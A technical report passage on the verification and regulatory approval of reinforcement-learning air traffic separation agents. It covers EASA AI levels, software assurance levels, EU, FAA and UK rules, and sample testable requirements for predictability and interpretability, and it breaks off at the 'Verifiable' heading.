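# Interpretability and verification requirements for machine-learned aircraft separation in air traffic control

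## How aircraft are kept apart and what a learned agent would do

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in good order through shared airspace. A human controller handles the central task, separation, by watching one block of airspace (a sector) on radar and telling pilots by radio what heading, height and speed to fly. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to choose those instructions instead. A regulator cannot check such a network by reading it, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights, not written rules. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one of these networks and adopts a requirement from older, non-learning research that any solution be "predictable, interpretable, and verifiable". Nobody can test a system against those three words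 as they stand, so most of the work of approval is turning them into testable requirements and then finding evidence that the system meets them.

The separation minimum is the least distance the rules allow between two aircraft. British trainees learn that in en-route airspace it is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Either one is enough, so an airliner may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual one. A loss of separation does not necessarily mean the aircraft are about to collide. For example, two jets at the same height and 4 miles apart have lost separation, but they may be flying away from each other.

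### The layers that prevent collisions

Traffic flow management starts earliest, hours to weeks in advance. Planners delay departures and reroute flights so that no sector receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. They manage the volume of traffic, while others decide which aircraft passes behind which.

Controllers keep aircraft apart by working minutes ahead. They compare the paths of the aircraft in their sector, spot conflicts and give instructions that remove them. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes iFACTS and iTEC as the most advanced British tools for this work. These tools forecast each aircraft's path from a model of its performance, help to identify possible conflicts, and let the controller try out an instruction before giving it. They do not suggest instructions,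 and the controller remains entirely responsible for the decision.

If a conflict slips through, a ground system known as short-term conflict alert extrapolates the radar tracks, typically up to about two minutes ahead, and warns the controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. The remedy is still the controller's to find. The last layer flies on the aircraft. A collision avoidance unit interrogates the transponders of nearby traffic and, in roughly the last half-minute, orders the crew to climb or descend; the units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one goes up and the other down, and the crews obey even if the controller has just told them something different. (Neural-network versions of the newest such system, ACAS X, have become a standard test case for mathematical proof.)

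A learned separation agent would work in the controller's layer. It would look at the traffic minutes ahead and choose headings, levels and speeds, either as advice to a controller or as instructions sent straight to the aircraft. The automation in the neighbouring layers is therefore a weak precedent for it. If flow management software is wrong about a thunderstorm, a controller will still keep the aircraft apart. On-board collision avoidance gives orders, but it only chooses between up and down, for a few seconds, in response to the nearest aircraft. A separation agent has to fit each instruction into everything else happening in the sector.

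### How little time there is

Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover the 5-mile minimum separation in 20 seconds. British radar refreshes every six seconds, so the aircraft come 1.5 miles closer between updates, and the radar updates only about three times in those 20 seconds.

Climbing or turning out of the conflict takes longer than that. An aircraft that climbs at 2,000 feet a minute needs 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, and in that time the pair close by 7.5 miles. To gain the height before the distance drops to 5 miles, it must start climbing when the other aircraft is at least 12.5 miles away. Turning takes even more distance. Suppose one aircraft turns 30 degrees and the other holds its course. If they are $d$ miles apart at the end of the turn, they will pass $d \sin 15°$ miles apart. To keep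 that above 5 miles, $d$ must be a little over 19 miles, which is about 77 seconds before they would have met. These figures leave out the time it takes to speak the instruction, hear the pilot read it back and roll the aircraft into the turn.

The current distance between aircraft is therefore a poor guide to action. A human or machine separating aircraft has to act on a forecast of their positions, and forecasts several minutes ahead have errors caused by wind, climb rates that vary with weight, and pilots who respond late.

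### How a machine learns the task

Most of the learned agents come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The designers have to specify the state (what the agent can observe), the actions open to it, and the reward. What training produces is a policy, a function that takes in a state and puts out an action. The aim of training is to make the total future reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

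$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Carvell and colleagues ran small action-stacking experiments as part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (Britain's main provider of air traffic control), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project has built its own simulator of British airspace. In the hardest task, two Boeing 757-300s cross an artificial sector at 30,000 feet and must stay 5 miles apart.

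The state consists of ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn needed to reach the next point on its route, the turn needed for the point after that, its distance from the centreline of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance between the aircraft and the direction from one to the other. The state omits speed and height, which is reasonable when both aircraft are of the same type and at the same level, but it means that this policy could not react to a difference in either.

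The agent can take five actions: turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. A real controller can give each aircraft well over a hundred instructions, and the researchers estimate the number is probably close to 200.

The reward is a weighted sum. One part penalises straying from the route, another penalises instructions that follow too soon after the last one, and the safety part is

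$$r_s = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right) e^{-(m/5)^2}$$

where $d$ is the present distance in nautical miles (the penalty applies below 150) and $m$ is the smallest distance that a forecast of the two paths predicts. With the aircraft 50 miles apart, a predicted collision scores −0.67 on every step, a predicted miss of exactly 5 miles −0.25, and a miss of 10 miles only −0.01. At the end come bonuses for reaching the right exit, for staying inside the sector and for issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. Separation is not among the bonuses, and nothing in the sum forbids a breach. A loss of separation costs points in the same currency as a detour, at a higher price. Anyone who reads a reward function as though it were a safety requirement should keep this in mind: it describes what training pushed towards, and the finished policy may or may not have got there.

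The policy is a neural network, a chain of layers in which each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on the result if it is positive. This one has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, and five outputs, for a total of about 5,200 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many to read as rules. The agent first trained for 2 million steps without the safety term, to learn to navigate, and then for 30 million steps with it. At six seconds a step, the second stage covered 50,000 hours of simulated traffic and took about 60 hours on a server.

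Ordinary code also processes the network's output before it reaches the pilot. To avoid sending "turn right 10 degrees" seven times, the researchers query the network repeatedly while simulated time is paused, add up the identical small turns, and send a single "turn right 70 degrees". On the easier task of navigation alone, an agent with no penalty for frequent instructions issued an average of 113 per episode. The penalty reduced that to 14.5, and combining turns reduced it to 7.2. The instruction a pilot hears therefore depends on both the network and this code, so evidence about the network alone does not cover it.

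### What the agents achieve, and where

Marc Brittain and Peng Wei's 2019 work shaped much of the field. According to Carvell and colleagues, Brittain and Wei treated separation as a multi-agent problem and trained the agents in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator. Each agent could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. All the aircraft flew at one level along several fixed routes and had to stay 3 nautical miles from the aircraft ahead and from crossing traffic. The results showed that reinforcement learning could perform a recognisable form of separation. But a controller limited to speed changes could not use turns or changes of level, the two instructions that resolve a head-on encounter.

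Later researchers relaxed some of these restrictions, but seldom all of them. In the same survey of earlier work, some agents turn aircraft but never climb them, and one works in three dimensions but with only a single pair of aircraft. The agent in Vouros et al. (2022) comes closer to the real job because it handles several aircraft and can change their headings, levels and speeds. However, its reward penalises only actual losses of separation, so a policy can score well even if aircraft miss each other narrowly and would have collided if one instruction had not arrived. Controllers learn to meet a stricter standard called ensured separation, which means leaving aircraft on paths that stay apart without further instructions.

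The Bluebird agent of 2026 does aim at that stricter standard, through the forecast in its reward. It lost separation once in 100 test episodes. A comparison agent with the same training budget, which chose among 37 actions and could turn an aircraft by up to 90 degrees at once, lost it nine times. This is decent evidence that a small set of actions makes learning easier, but very weak evidence of safety, because one failure in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 5 in 100, and the trials covered only two identical aircraft at one level. The Bluebird agent also issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour episode, about 40 for each aircraft, although its reward set the target at fewer than 30. Sent by radio, these would amount to nearly three calls a minute for two aircraft.

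Li and colleagues' agent runs on board the aircraft. It observes its own state and that of the three nearest aircraft, then picks one of 27 combinations of heading, speed and level change. They had noticed that learned policies tend to settle on one manoeuvre and get stuck when something blocks it. To keep several good manoeuvres available for the same conflict, they use a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and refines it step by step into an action. In the densest simulated traffic, they report a success rate of 94.1 per cent and about 59 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best learned method.

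Both figures are for comparing methods. A 94.1 per cent success rate leaves about 6 cases in 100 unsuccessful, and a regulator cannot work out the number of dangerous encounters per flight hour from a reduction relative to a rival method. The design also conflicts with the first of the three adjectives, because a policy that draws on random noise can respond to the same situation in different ways unless its designers fix the random draw. An agent on board an aircraft is also a different kind of product from one in a control centre and must satisfy different rules. Li and colleagues expect extensive technical and safety validation before anyone deploys learned agents.

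### What is in operation now

In January 2026 the NATS researchers and their partners stated that no system anywhere automates the controller's decisions. The nearest candidate Carvell and colleagues named in their paper on human-in-the-loop testing was ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It was not in operation, and it relies on hand-built heuristics rather than learning.

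Eight months later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a flow-management tool that many headlines described as AI for air traffic control. It combines some 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and staffing, to predict where congestion will form, and it recommends changes to schedules and routes. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* gives SMART's planning horizon as hours, days and even weeks, whereas a controller works minutes ahead.

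Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes how FAA specialists in Washington analyse the tool's output and forward proposals to the national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or decline them. This process is too slow to resolve a conflict with 77 seconds to run. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for separation. It also says the tool will identify "potential conflicts before they occur", but the context is schedules, airport capacity and routes before departure, so these are clashes between plans rather than predicted breaches of the separation minimum.

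The developer of SMART and the controllers' union both say that the tool will not take over air traffic control. The chief executive of the developer, Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the project is "not about automating air traffic control". The union's president had already said in April that "Humans will separate airplanes", as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The union has since said that it took no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

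Even so, SMART has faced questions about its approval. It went into use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend it until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked what standards the tool would have to meet before it was used nationwide. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en-route centres and reported that 180 flights had been rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes each. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

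## Finding the rules that apply and the level of approval needed

Members of Congress asked the FAA what standards SMART would have to meet. For a separation agent, the standards depend on how much the machine decides and how much harm its failure could cause. The applicant classifies the system on both scales before looking up the rules. European regulators have worked out both scales in detail, so their scheme is a reasonable starting point even for a system that will run elsewhere.

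### How much the machine decides

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies much of the equipment covered by them. It classifies AI into four levels, summarised in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without interacting with a user and has no link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person take in information, analyse it or make a decision. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

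The level applies to the product rather than to the trained network inside it. For example, a network might receive the positions of two converging airliners and pick a turn for one of them. An engineer could install the same weights in an adviser, a supervised executor and an autonomous system, and each product would have a different level.

The adviser shows the turn on the controller's screen as a suggestion, and the controller decides whether to accept it and speaks the instruction. This is Level 1. EASA's newest draft splits that level in two, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters. Level 1A covers systems that sharpen what a person perceives, and Level 1B covers those that help a person choose an action. The adviser is 1B because it suggests a turn, whereas a display that only highlighted the conflict would be 1A.

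The supervised executor sends the turn straight to the aircraft by data link. The controller watches and can cancel or replace it, which makes the product Level 2. The draft distinguishes cooperation (2A), where the AI helps a person achieve their goal, from collaboration (2B), where the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation. An agent that carries out the controller's plan for one pair of aircraft would be 2A. If it managed half the traffic in the sector and negotiated with the controller over the rest, it would be 2B.

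At 3A and 3B, the autonomous system has full authority. A person stands by at a distance at 3A and steps in when the system raises an alert, but nobody does this at 3B.

Applicants are most likely to choose the wrong level when deciding between Levels 2 and 3, because a controller can have an override button but too little time to use it. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". In a head-on encounter at airliner speeds, a 30-degree turn has to be complete about 77 seconds before the aircraft would meet. If the agent sends its instruction three minutes before they would meet, the controller has about 100 seconds to notice a bad instruction, think of a better one and get the pilot to fly it. If the agent waits until 90 seconds before, the controller has 13 seconds. Nobody can supervise a separation decision in that time, so a regulator would be right to treat the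 product as Level 3, whatever level the applicant claims.

Advisers have a milder version of the same problem. The Bluebird agent issued 81 instructions for two aircraft in half an hour, or one every 22 seconds. A controller handling a dozen aircraft who received suggestions at a similar rate would probably start accepting them unchecked, and the system would in effect be making the decisions. The applicant therefore needs evidence of how controllers actually use the product, as well as a description of its intended use.

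### How much harm a failure could do

Aviation engineers use assurance levels to account for the harm a failure could do, which the AI level does not measure. The worse the potential harm, the more rigorous the development evidence must be. Aircraft equipment has development assurance levels, with A the strictest. Ground systems have software assurance levels (SWALs). The European guideline ED-153 has four, with SWAL 1 the strictest. Another common ground standard, published as ED-109A in Europe and DO-278A in the United States, has six assurance levels, also with 1 the strictest. The numbering can confuse newcomers because "Level 1" can mean either an AI that only assists a person or software that needs the most rigorous evidence.

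Analysts set a SWAL by judging how severe the worst credible effect of a software failure would be and how likely the failure is to lead to that effect. European analysts have long used a Eurocontrol scale to rate severity. An accident is the most severe, followed by a serious incident, such as two aircraft closing to less than half the separation minimum with nobody fully in control. The same loss of separation is rated less severe if the controller or the crew are already recovering from it, and a small infringement under control is rated lower still.

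If the network picks a turn that clears the second aircraft but points the first at a third, the worst effect in all three products is a collision. The products differ in how many people could stop it. With the adviser, the controller has to accept the bad turn before it takes effect. With the supervised executor, the turn reaches the pilot immediately and the controller has to catch it afterwards. With the autonomous system, no controller checks the turn. Short-term conflict alert and on-board collision avoidance may still save the aircraft, but analysts generally take no credit for them because they are last resorts. An analysis along these lines might put the adviser at SWAL 3, the executor at SWAL 2 and the autonomous system at SWAL 1. These levels are illustrative, and a real allocation would come from a hazard analysis of a particular sector and its traffic.

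The adviser can also fail by missing a conflict. A controller who has come to depend on its prompts may have stopped looking for conflicts unaided, so an adviser can need a stricter assurance level than its modest role suggests. EASA says the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

The assurance level can also determine whether an application is worth starting. In the first issue of its machine-learning guidance, in December 2021, EASA did not expect to accept machine-learned components at SWAL 1 or 2 until it had more experience with them. It also ruled out lowering the assurance level of the machine-learned parts. A separation agent with authority to act is likely to need SWAL 1 or 2, so an applicant should settle this with EASA before paying for any other evidence.

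The 2026 draft is more flexible on one point. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to reduce the required assurance level by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each claim. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, which probably rules it out for much of what a separation agent does. The Bluebird agent's 100 simulated episodes would also not support a claim that it makes operations safer overall.

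### The binding rules in Europe

The requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act apply to suppliers of air traffic systems indirectly, through aviation rules. Section 2 covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 of the Act amends Regulation 2018/1139, the basic law of European aviation safety, to oblige the European Commission to take Section 2 into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. The requirements will affect suppliers once those rules exist.

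Most of the rules for AI in aviation do not exist yet. EASA's terms of reference for developing them, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks. EASA will first propose a general framework in response to the AI Act, then develop general guidance on how to comply. It will then adapt the rules for each aviation domain that Article 108 covers, and finally the rules for other domains such as aerodromes. It intends to amend 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks, including the three that matter most here and the one on controller licensing. Until it does, the existing rules apply to a neural network as they do to any other software.

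Regulation 2017/373 governs the organisations that provide air traffic services. It treats a provider's people, procedures and equipment as one "functional system". A provider that wants to change any part of this system must assess whether the change is safe and notify its national authority, which may review the assessment before the change takes effect. A separation agent would change all three parts, because it adds equipment, alters the controllers' work and requires new procedures.

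Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 cover the equipment and the organisations that design or produce it. The equipment needs one of three kinds of attestation. The strictest is a certificate from EASA, followed by a declaration of compliance by the manufacturer and then a simpler statement of compliance. Equipment that controllers use to ensure separation or prevent collisions needs a certificate under Article 4(1)(b). *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (Garcia-Chico, 2025) lists flight data processors, conflict alerts and monitoring aids among its examples. Tools that only put arrivals and departures in an efficient order need a statement of compliance.

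The approval required depends on what the equipment is for. An agent that suggests how to resolve conflicts is clearly for separation, so a supplier can't save itself a good deal of work by presenting it as an efficiency tool. Where one product combines functions that need different attestations, Garcia-Chico says the strictest method applies.

The supplier might instead ship the agent as an extra feature of a flight data processor that already has a certificate. EASA's proposed guidance does allow extra functions outside the certificate if the manufacturer shows that they do not interfere with the certified ones. The certificate would then give no assurance about the agent. A provider that used it for separation would still be using uncertified equipment for a purpose that Article 4 reserves for certified equipment. (Garcia-Chico was presenting guidance on which EASA took comments until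 23 January 2026, so its wording may change, but Article 4 is already law.)

The certificate also needs a basis, meaning the requirements that the system must meet. Garcia-Chico describes this basis as EASA's detailed specifications, any deviations that EASA accepts, and special conditions. No detailed specification in force covers a learned separation function. EASA would most likely fill this gap with a special condition, which is a requirement it writes for a novel feature that the ordinary specifications do not cover.

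EASA has already made its machine learning guidance compulsory for some aircraft projects. Some applicants for certification wanted to put neural networks in their systems, and EASA decided that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. Its special condition SC-AI-01, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), therefore required these applicants to comply with every applicable objective in EASA's guidance for Level 1 machine learning, which had no legal force on its own. SC-AI-01 does not cover control centres, but EASA could make the guidance compulsory there in the same way.

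### Where reinforcement learning and Level 3 stand

EASA has since updated its guidance, publishing Issue 02 of its Concept Paper in March 2024. EASA describes this issue as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance. It covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA left Level 3 for later. EASA can refer to the paper in an individual certification project but does not guarantee approval to applicants who follow it.

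Issue 02 includes two worked examples from air traffic management. One predicts climb and descent rates, and the other helps space arriving aircraft. Neither chooses a manoeuvre to resolve a conflict, so they are useful examples to follow for a trajectory predictor but much less useful for a separation agent.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft on which it collects comments before making a decision. EASA proposes new detailed specifications for AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the scope as Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning. A supervised model learns from examples that come with the right answer, while an unsupervised model finds patterns in data without answers. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension, along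 with knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems.

The omission follows from the terms of reference, which tie the rulemaking to Issue 02. There is also a technical difficulty, because a regulator can examine a fixed set of examples before training begins, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own experience by acting in a simulator. Much of the scrutiny therefore has to move to the simulator and the reward. Comments on the NPA closed on 10 March 2026, and EASA still described it as a proposal in September.

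EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) says this version adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and explores Level 3, including operations with no human user present. The draft is the first EASA document to cover both reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a separation agent, and Level 3, the most ambitious use of one. Compliance with the draft is voluntary and is not enough to obtain approval.

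EASA also planned a second NPA for 2026 to carry the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) and Unmanned Airspace reported. Providers and manufacturers of air traffic systems are waiting for this proposal, but EASA had not released it for public comment by 2 December 2026. By then, EASA's public consultation list had three numbered proposals for the year, on aerodromes, environmental standards and large aeroplanes. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* explains that the agency consults some governments and experts separately, so a draft may have circulated among them.

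At the end of 2026, NPA 2025-07 does not fully cover any of the three products. It covers the level of an adviser trained by reinforcement learning, but not the training method. For an autonomous system that learned from recordings of controllers, it covers the training method but not the level. It covers neither for an autonomous reinforcement learning agent.

A developer could try to get round this by training a second network to imitate a reinforcement learning agent. The second network would count as supervised learning, and a regulator could inspect its fixed set of training examples. But the answers in those examples would come from the original agent, which is outside the scope of the proposed specifications. A regulator should ask for evidence about that agent too, because it most needs checking and the imitation would otherwise hide it.

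An applicant who cannot wait for the final issue has little choice but to work from Proposed Issue 03 and agree with EASA in advance, as part of the certification basis, which objectives will apply. The final text may differ from the draft after the applicant has paid for the evidence.

### The United States: the operator is part of the regulator

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in the summer of 2024, is a plan for developing ways to approve AI and creates no new requirements. The FAA does not sort systems by EASA's levels. It puts more emphasis on whether a system finishes learning before it enters service or keeps learning in use. The Bluebird agent has frozen weights, so it computes the same function every day, and engineers can test it before deployment and expect the results to remain relevant. If its weights changed in operation, it would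 no longer be the system they tested.

The roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. SMART partly fits that pattern because it leaves separation to controllers, but its introduction has not produced a public template for approving riskier uses.

The applicable rules are hard to identify partly because Europe and the United States divide responsibility for equipment differently. A European manufacturer applies to EASA for a certificate and sells the equipment to a provider, which a national authority oversees. In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization. It buys the equipment, decides whether to accept it and puts it into service. A manufacturer of a separation agent for American control centres would therefore be a contractor meeting the FAA's specifications and would have no European-style certificate to apply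 for.

The FAA has separated the roles internally to address the conflict of interest. Under an order dating from 2005, a safety oversight office outside the Air Traffic Organization supervises it. The Air Traffic Organization analyses the hazards of a proposed change under its own safety management system and documents how it will control them. The oversight office must approve the controls for high-risk hazards, as well as any changes to separation minima. A learned agent that issued instructions would almost certainly involve high-risk hazards, so it would need the office's approval.

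This arrangement gives the decision a second review, but the reviewers work for the same agency as the people they check. Outsiders also see much less than they would if a company had to apply to an independent regulator. A supplier should find out early what evidence the oversight office will expect, because the contract with the Air Traffic Organization may not specify it.

### The United Kingdom: European rules up to a point

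Britain kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law when it left the EU. NATS would therefore have to assess a separation agent as a change to its functional system and notify the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), much as a French or German provider would notify its own authority. The AI Act and the two equipment regulations of 2023 came later, so they were not carried over. An EASA certificate might be useful evidence in Britain, but it would not by itself determine whether the agent could be used there.

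The CAA's 2024 AI strategy builds on the British government's general principles for AI, which include safety, transparency and accountability. These principles identify the subjects an applicant should address, but they don't set the thresholds a system that separates aircraft must meet. The applicant and the CAA would have to work those out together. This gap matters in practice because NATS is a partner in Project Bluebird.

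Anyone searching for British rules may also find SC-AI-01, an EASA special condition that the CAA has posted on its consultation website. It is labelled on its cover sheet as an initial airworthiness document. It covers machine learning in small aeroplanes and sets no requirements for air traffic services.

### The instruments compared

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal force | AI levels covered | Learning methods covered |
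|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on the Commission when it writes aviation rules | Does not use EASA's levels | Not limited to particular methods |
| EU | Regulation 2017/373 | Binding on air traffic service providers | None specified | None specified |
| EU | Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Binding on equipment and on its designers and producers | None specified | None specified |
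| EU | Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | 1 and 2 | Machine learning, without reinforcement learning |
| EU | NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposal | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EU | Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Adds 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| EU | SC-AI-01 (2022), aircraft only | Binding on the certification projects concerned | 1 | Machine learning within the 2021 guidance |
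| US | FAA roadmap (2024) | Strategy | Does not use EASA's levels | Distinguishes frozen systems from those that keep learning |
| US | FAA air traffic safety oversight order (2005) | Binding within the FAA | None specified | None specified |
| UK | Regulation 2017/373 as kept in British law | Binding on air traffic service providers | None specified | None specified |
| UK | CAA strategy on AI (2024) | Policy | No approval criteria by level | No approval criteria by method |

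## Turning predictable, interpretable and verifiable into testable requirements

After EASA and an applicant agree which objectives apply, they must write down what the agent has to do, in statements that a test could prove false. Under EASA's definition, which comes from an aircraft engineering standard, a correct requirement is unambiguous, verifiable, unique, consistent with the other requirements, and necessary. "The agent shall be predictable" is too ambiguous to qualify, because engineers use "predictable" for at least four different properties.

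EASA defines these properties in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which does not cover reinforcement learning. Most of the definitions describe the finished model's behaviour, though, so an applicant can use them regardless of how the model was trained. The thresholds in the sample requirements here are illustrative, and a real project would take them from its hazard analysis.

### Predictable

A system is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. A network with frozen weights is nearly deterministic by default, but Li and colleagues' diffusion-based agent is not, because it starts from random noise. Graphics processors can also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding and can swap the ranking of two actions with almost equal scores.

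A deterministic agent can still surprise a controller. The Bluebird agent's inputs include the time since each aircraft's last instruction, so two radar pictures that look the same can lead to different turns.

A second meaning is that a small change of input should not cause a large change of output. EASA calls this the stability of the model:

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

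Here $x$ and $x'$ are two traffic situations and $f$ is the policy. The applicant must choose $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and a measure of distance between situations that combines miles, degrees and seconds. The error in the radar data is a sensible choice for $\delta$, since the agent cannot distinguish situations that differ by less.

The output side is harder. In a head-on encounter, a left turn and a right turn may both work. As one aircraft's starting position moves sideways, the policy will at some point switch from one turn to the other, and at that point a shift of a metre reverses the instruction. Any policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions has such boundaries, unless it always chooses the same action. A requirement copied directly from the formula, with a small $\varepsilon$, would therefore reject every useful agent of this kind. Safety requires that both instructions work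 near the boundary, and that the agent does not alternate between them as the radar updates.

EASA defines predictability as the degree to which a system's state can be correctly forecast in quantitative terms, but does not specify who makes the forecast. An engineer can run a copy of the network to see what it will do, while a controller can rely only on training and experience. To test whether controllers can anticipate the agent, researchers could pause a simulation and ask them which aircraft it will move next, and how. The test should include conflicts with several workable solutions, because the answer is easy to predict when only one turn is possible. A high score would not show that the agent is safe, since controllers may correctly anticipate an unsafe turn.

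The last meaning concerns the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. EASA expects applicants to state the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and any dependencies between parameters. For example, a separation agent might be designed for 15 aircraft in clear weather but only 8 when thunderstorms close half the sector.

EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one parameter, a corner case if it is rare on two or more, and an outlier if it falls outside the range of at least one. A novelty is inside the domain on every listed parameter, but would fall outside it if the designers had included a parameter they missed. The Bluebird agent has no input for speed, so a domain defined by its ten inputs would omit speed. A light jet flying 100 knots slower than the airliners would then be a novelty, and a check against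 the listed parameters would not detect it.

Three requirements that an agent could fail are:

- For any two situations in the domain that differ by less than the radar error, the agent shall give the same instruction, or two instructions that each keep the aircraft apart in both situations.
- In 500 paused situations, trained controllers shall correctly name the aircraft and the manoeuvre at least 90 per cent of the time.
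- The system shall warn the controller within six seconds when traffic leaves the domain, and five minutes ahead when flight plans show that it will.

### Interpretable

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways. In one common usage, an interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, while an explainable one needs a separate account of what it did. Other researchers treat the words as synonyms.

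Project Bluebird also has an agent that is interpretable in the strict sense. Hawk, which Carvell and colleagues describe, chooses instructions with a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts. An engineer can trace any instruction back through the tree, which nobody can do with the 5,200 numbers in the Bluebird network. An applicant who promises an "interpretable" network of that kind is promising explanations, and the requirement should use that word.

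EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the explanations that users need during operation from those that developers, certifiers and investigators need before or after it, and divides its 19 objectives the same way.

| EASA objectives | Mainly for | What the applicant should do |
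|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Developers, certifiers, investigators | Identify who needs explanations and why, and document the methods that provide them |
| EXP-04 | Developers, certifiers, investigators | Provide an indication of confidence in each output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-08 | Developers, certifiers, investigators | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence against their limits, and record the results |
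| EXP-09 | Developers, certifiers, investigators | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after the event |
| EXP-10 | Controllers | Identify which outputs need explaining |
| EXP-11 and EXP-12 | Controllers | Make explanations clear, and useful for judging whether a decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Controllers | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it where the system allows customisation |
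| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Controllers | Set the timing, and provide more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Controllers | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Controllers | Train users to respond to monitoring alerts, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions |

EXP-12 is the easiest of the controllers' objectives to turn into a test. Researchers can insert faulty instructions into a simulation and count how many the controllers reject, with and without explanations. The comparison matters because a plausible explanation could make controllers more willing to accept a faulty instruction.

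EASA says that a real-time explanation does not help a user in a time-critical situation. If the applicant applies the timing objective on that basis, a controller with 13 seconds to judge an instruction would have to do so without knowing the reason for it. When the safety argument relies on the controller to catch mistakes, the agent must present its instruction and reason earlier. Otherwise, the applicant should not count the controller as a safeguard.

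EXP-17 may be the hardest to meet because EASA suggests ways to achieve clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for validity. A display might highlight a second aircraft as the reason for a turn when the network was responding to the distance from the route's centreline. The controller would find this explanation clear even though it was false. One check is to remove the highlighted aircraft from the input and see whether the instruction changes.

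An autonomous system with no user present needs no explanations during operation, but EASA still expects to require explanations for developers and investigators. Investigators need recordings that let them reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs in order. They also need to see when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may mean recording the controller's voice or images of the workstation.

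An applicant could write these requirements for the two audiences:

- Controllers shall reject at least 95 of 100 faulty instructions inserted into simulator sessions, each within ten seconds of its appearance.
- When an explanation gives another aircraft as the reason for an instruction, removing that aircraft from the input shall change the instruction in at least 95 per cent of cases.
- Investigators shall be able to reproduce every instruction from the past 30 days exactly, using only the recorded data.

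The last of these depends on determinism. A diffusion-based agent would pass only if the recorder also stored its random noise.

### Verifiable

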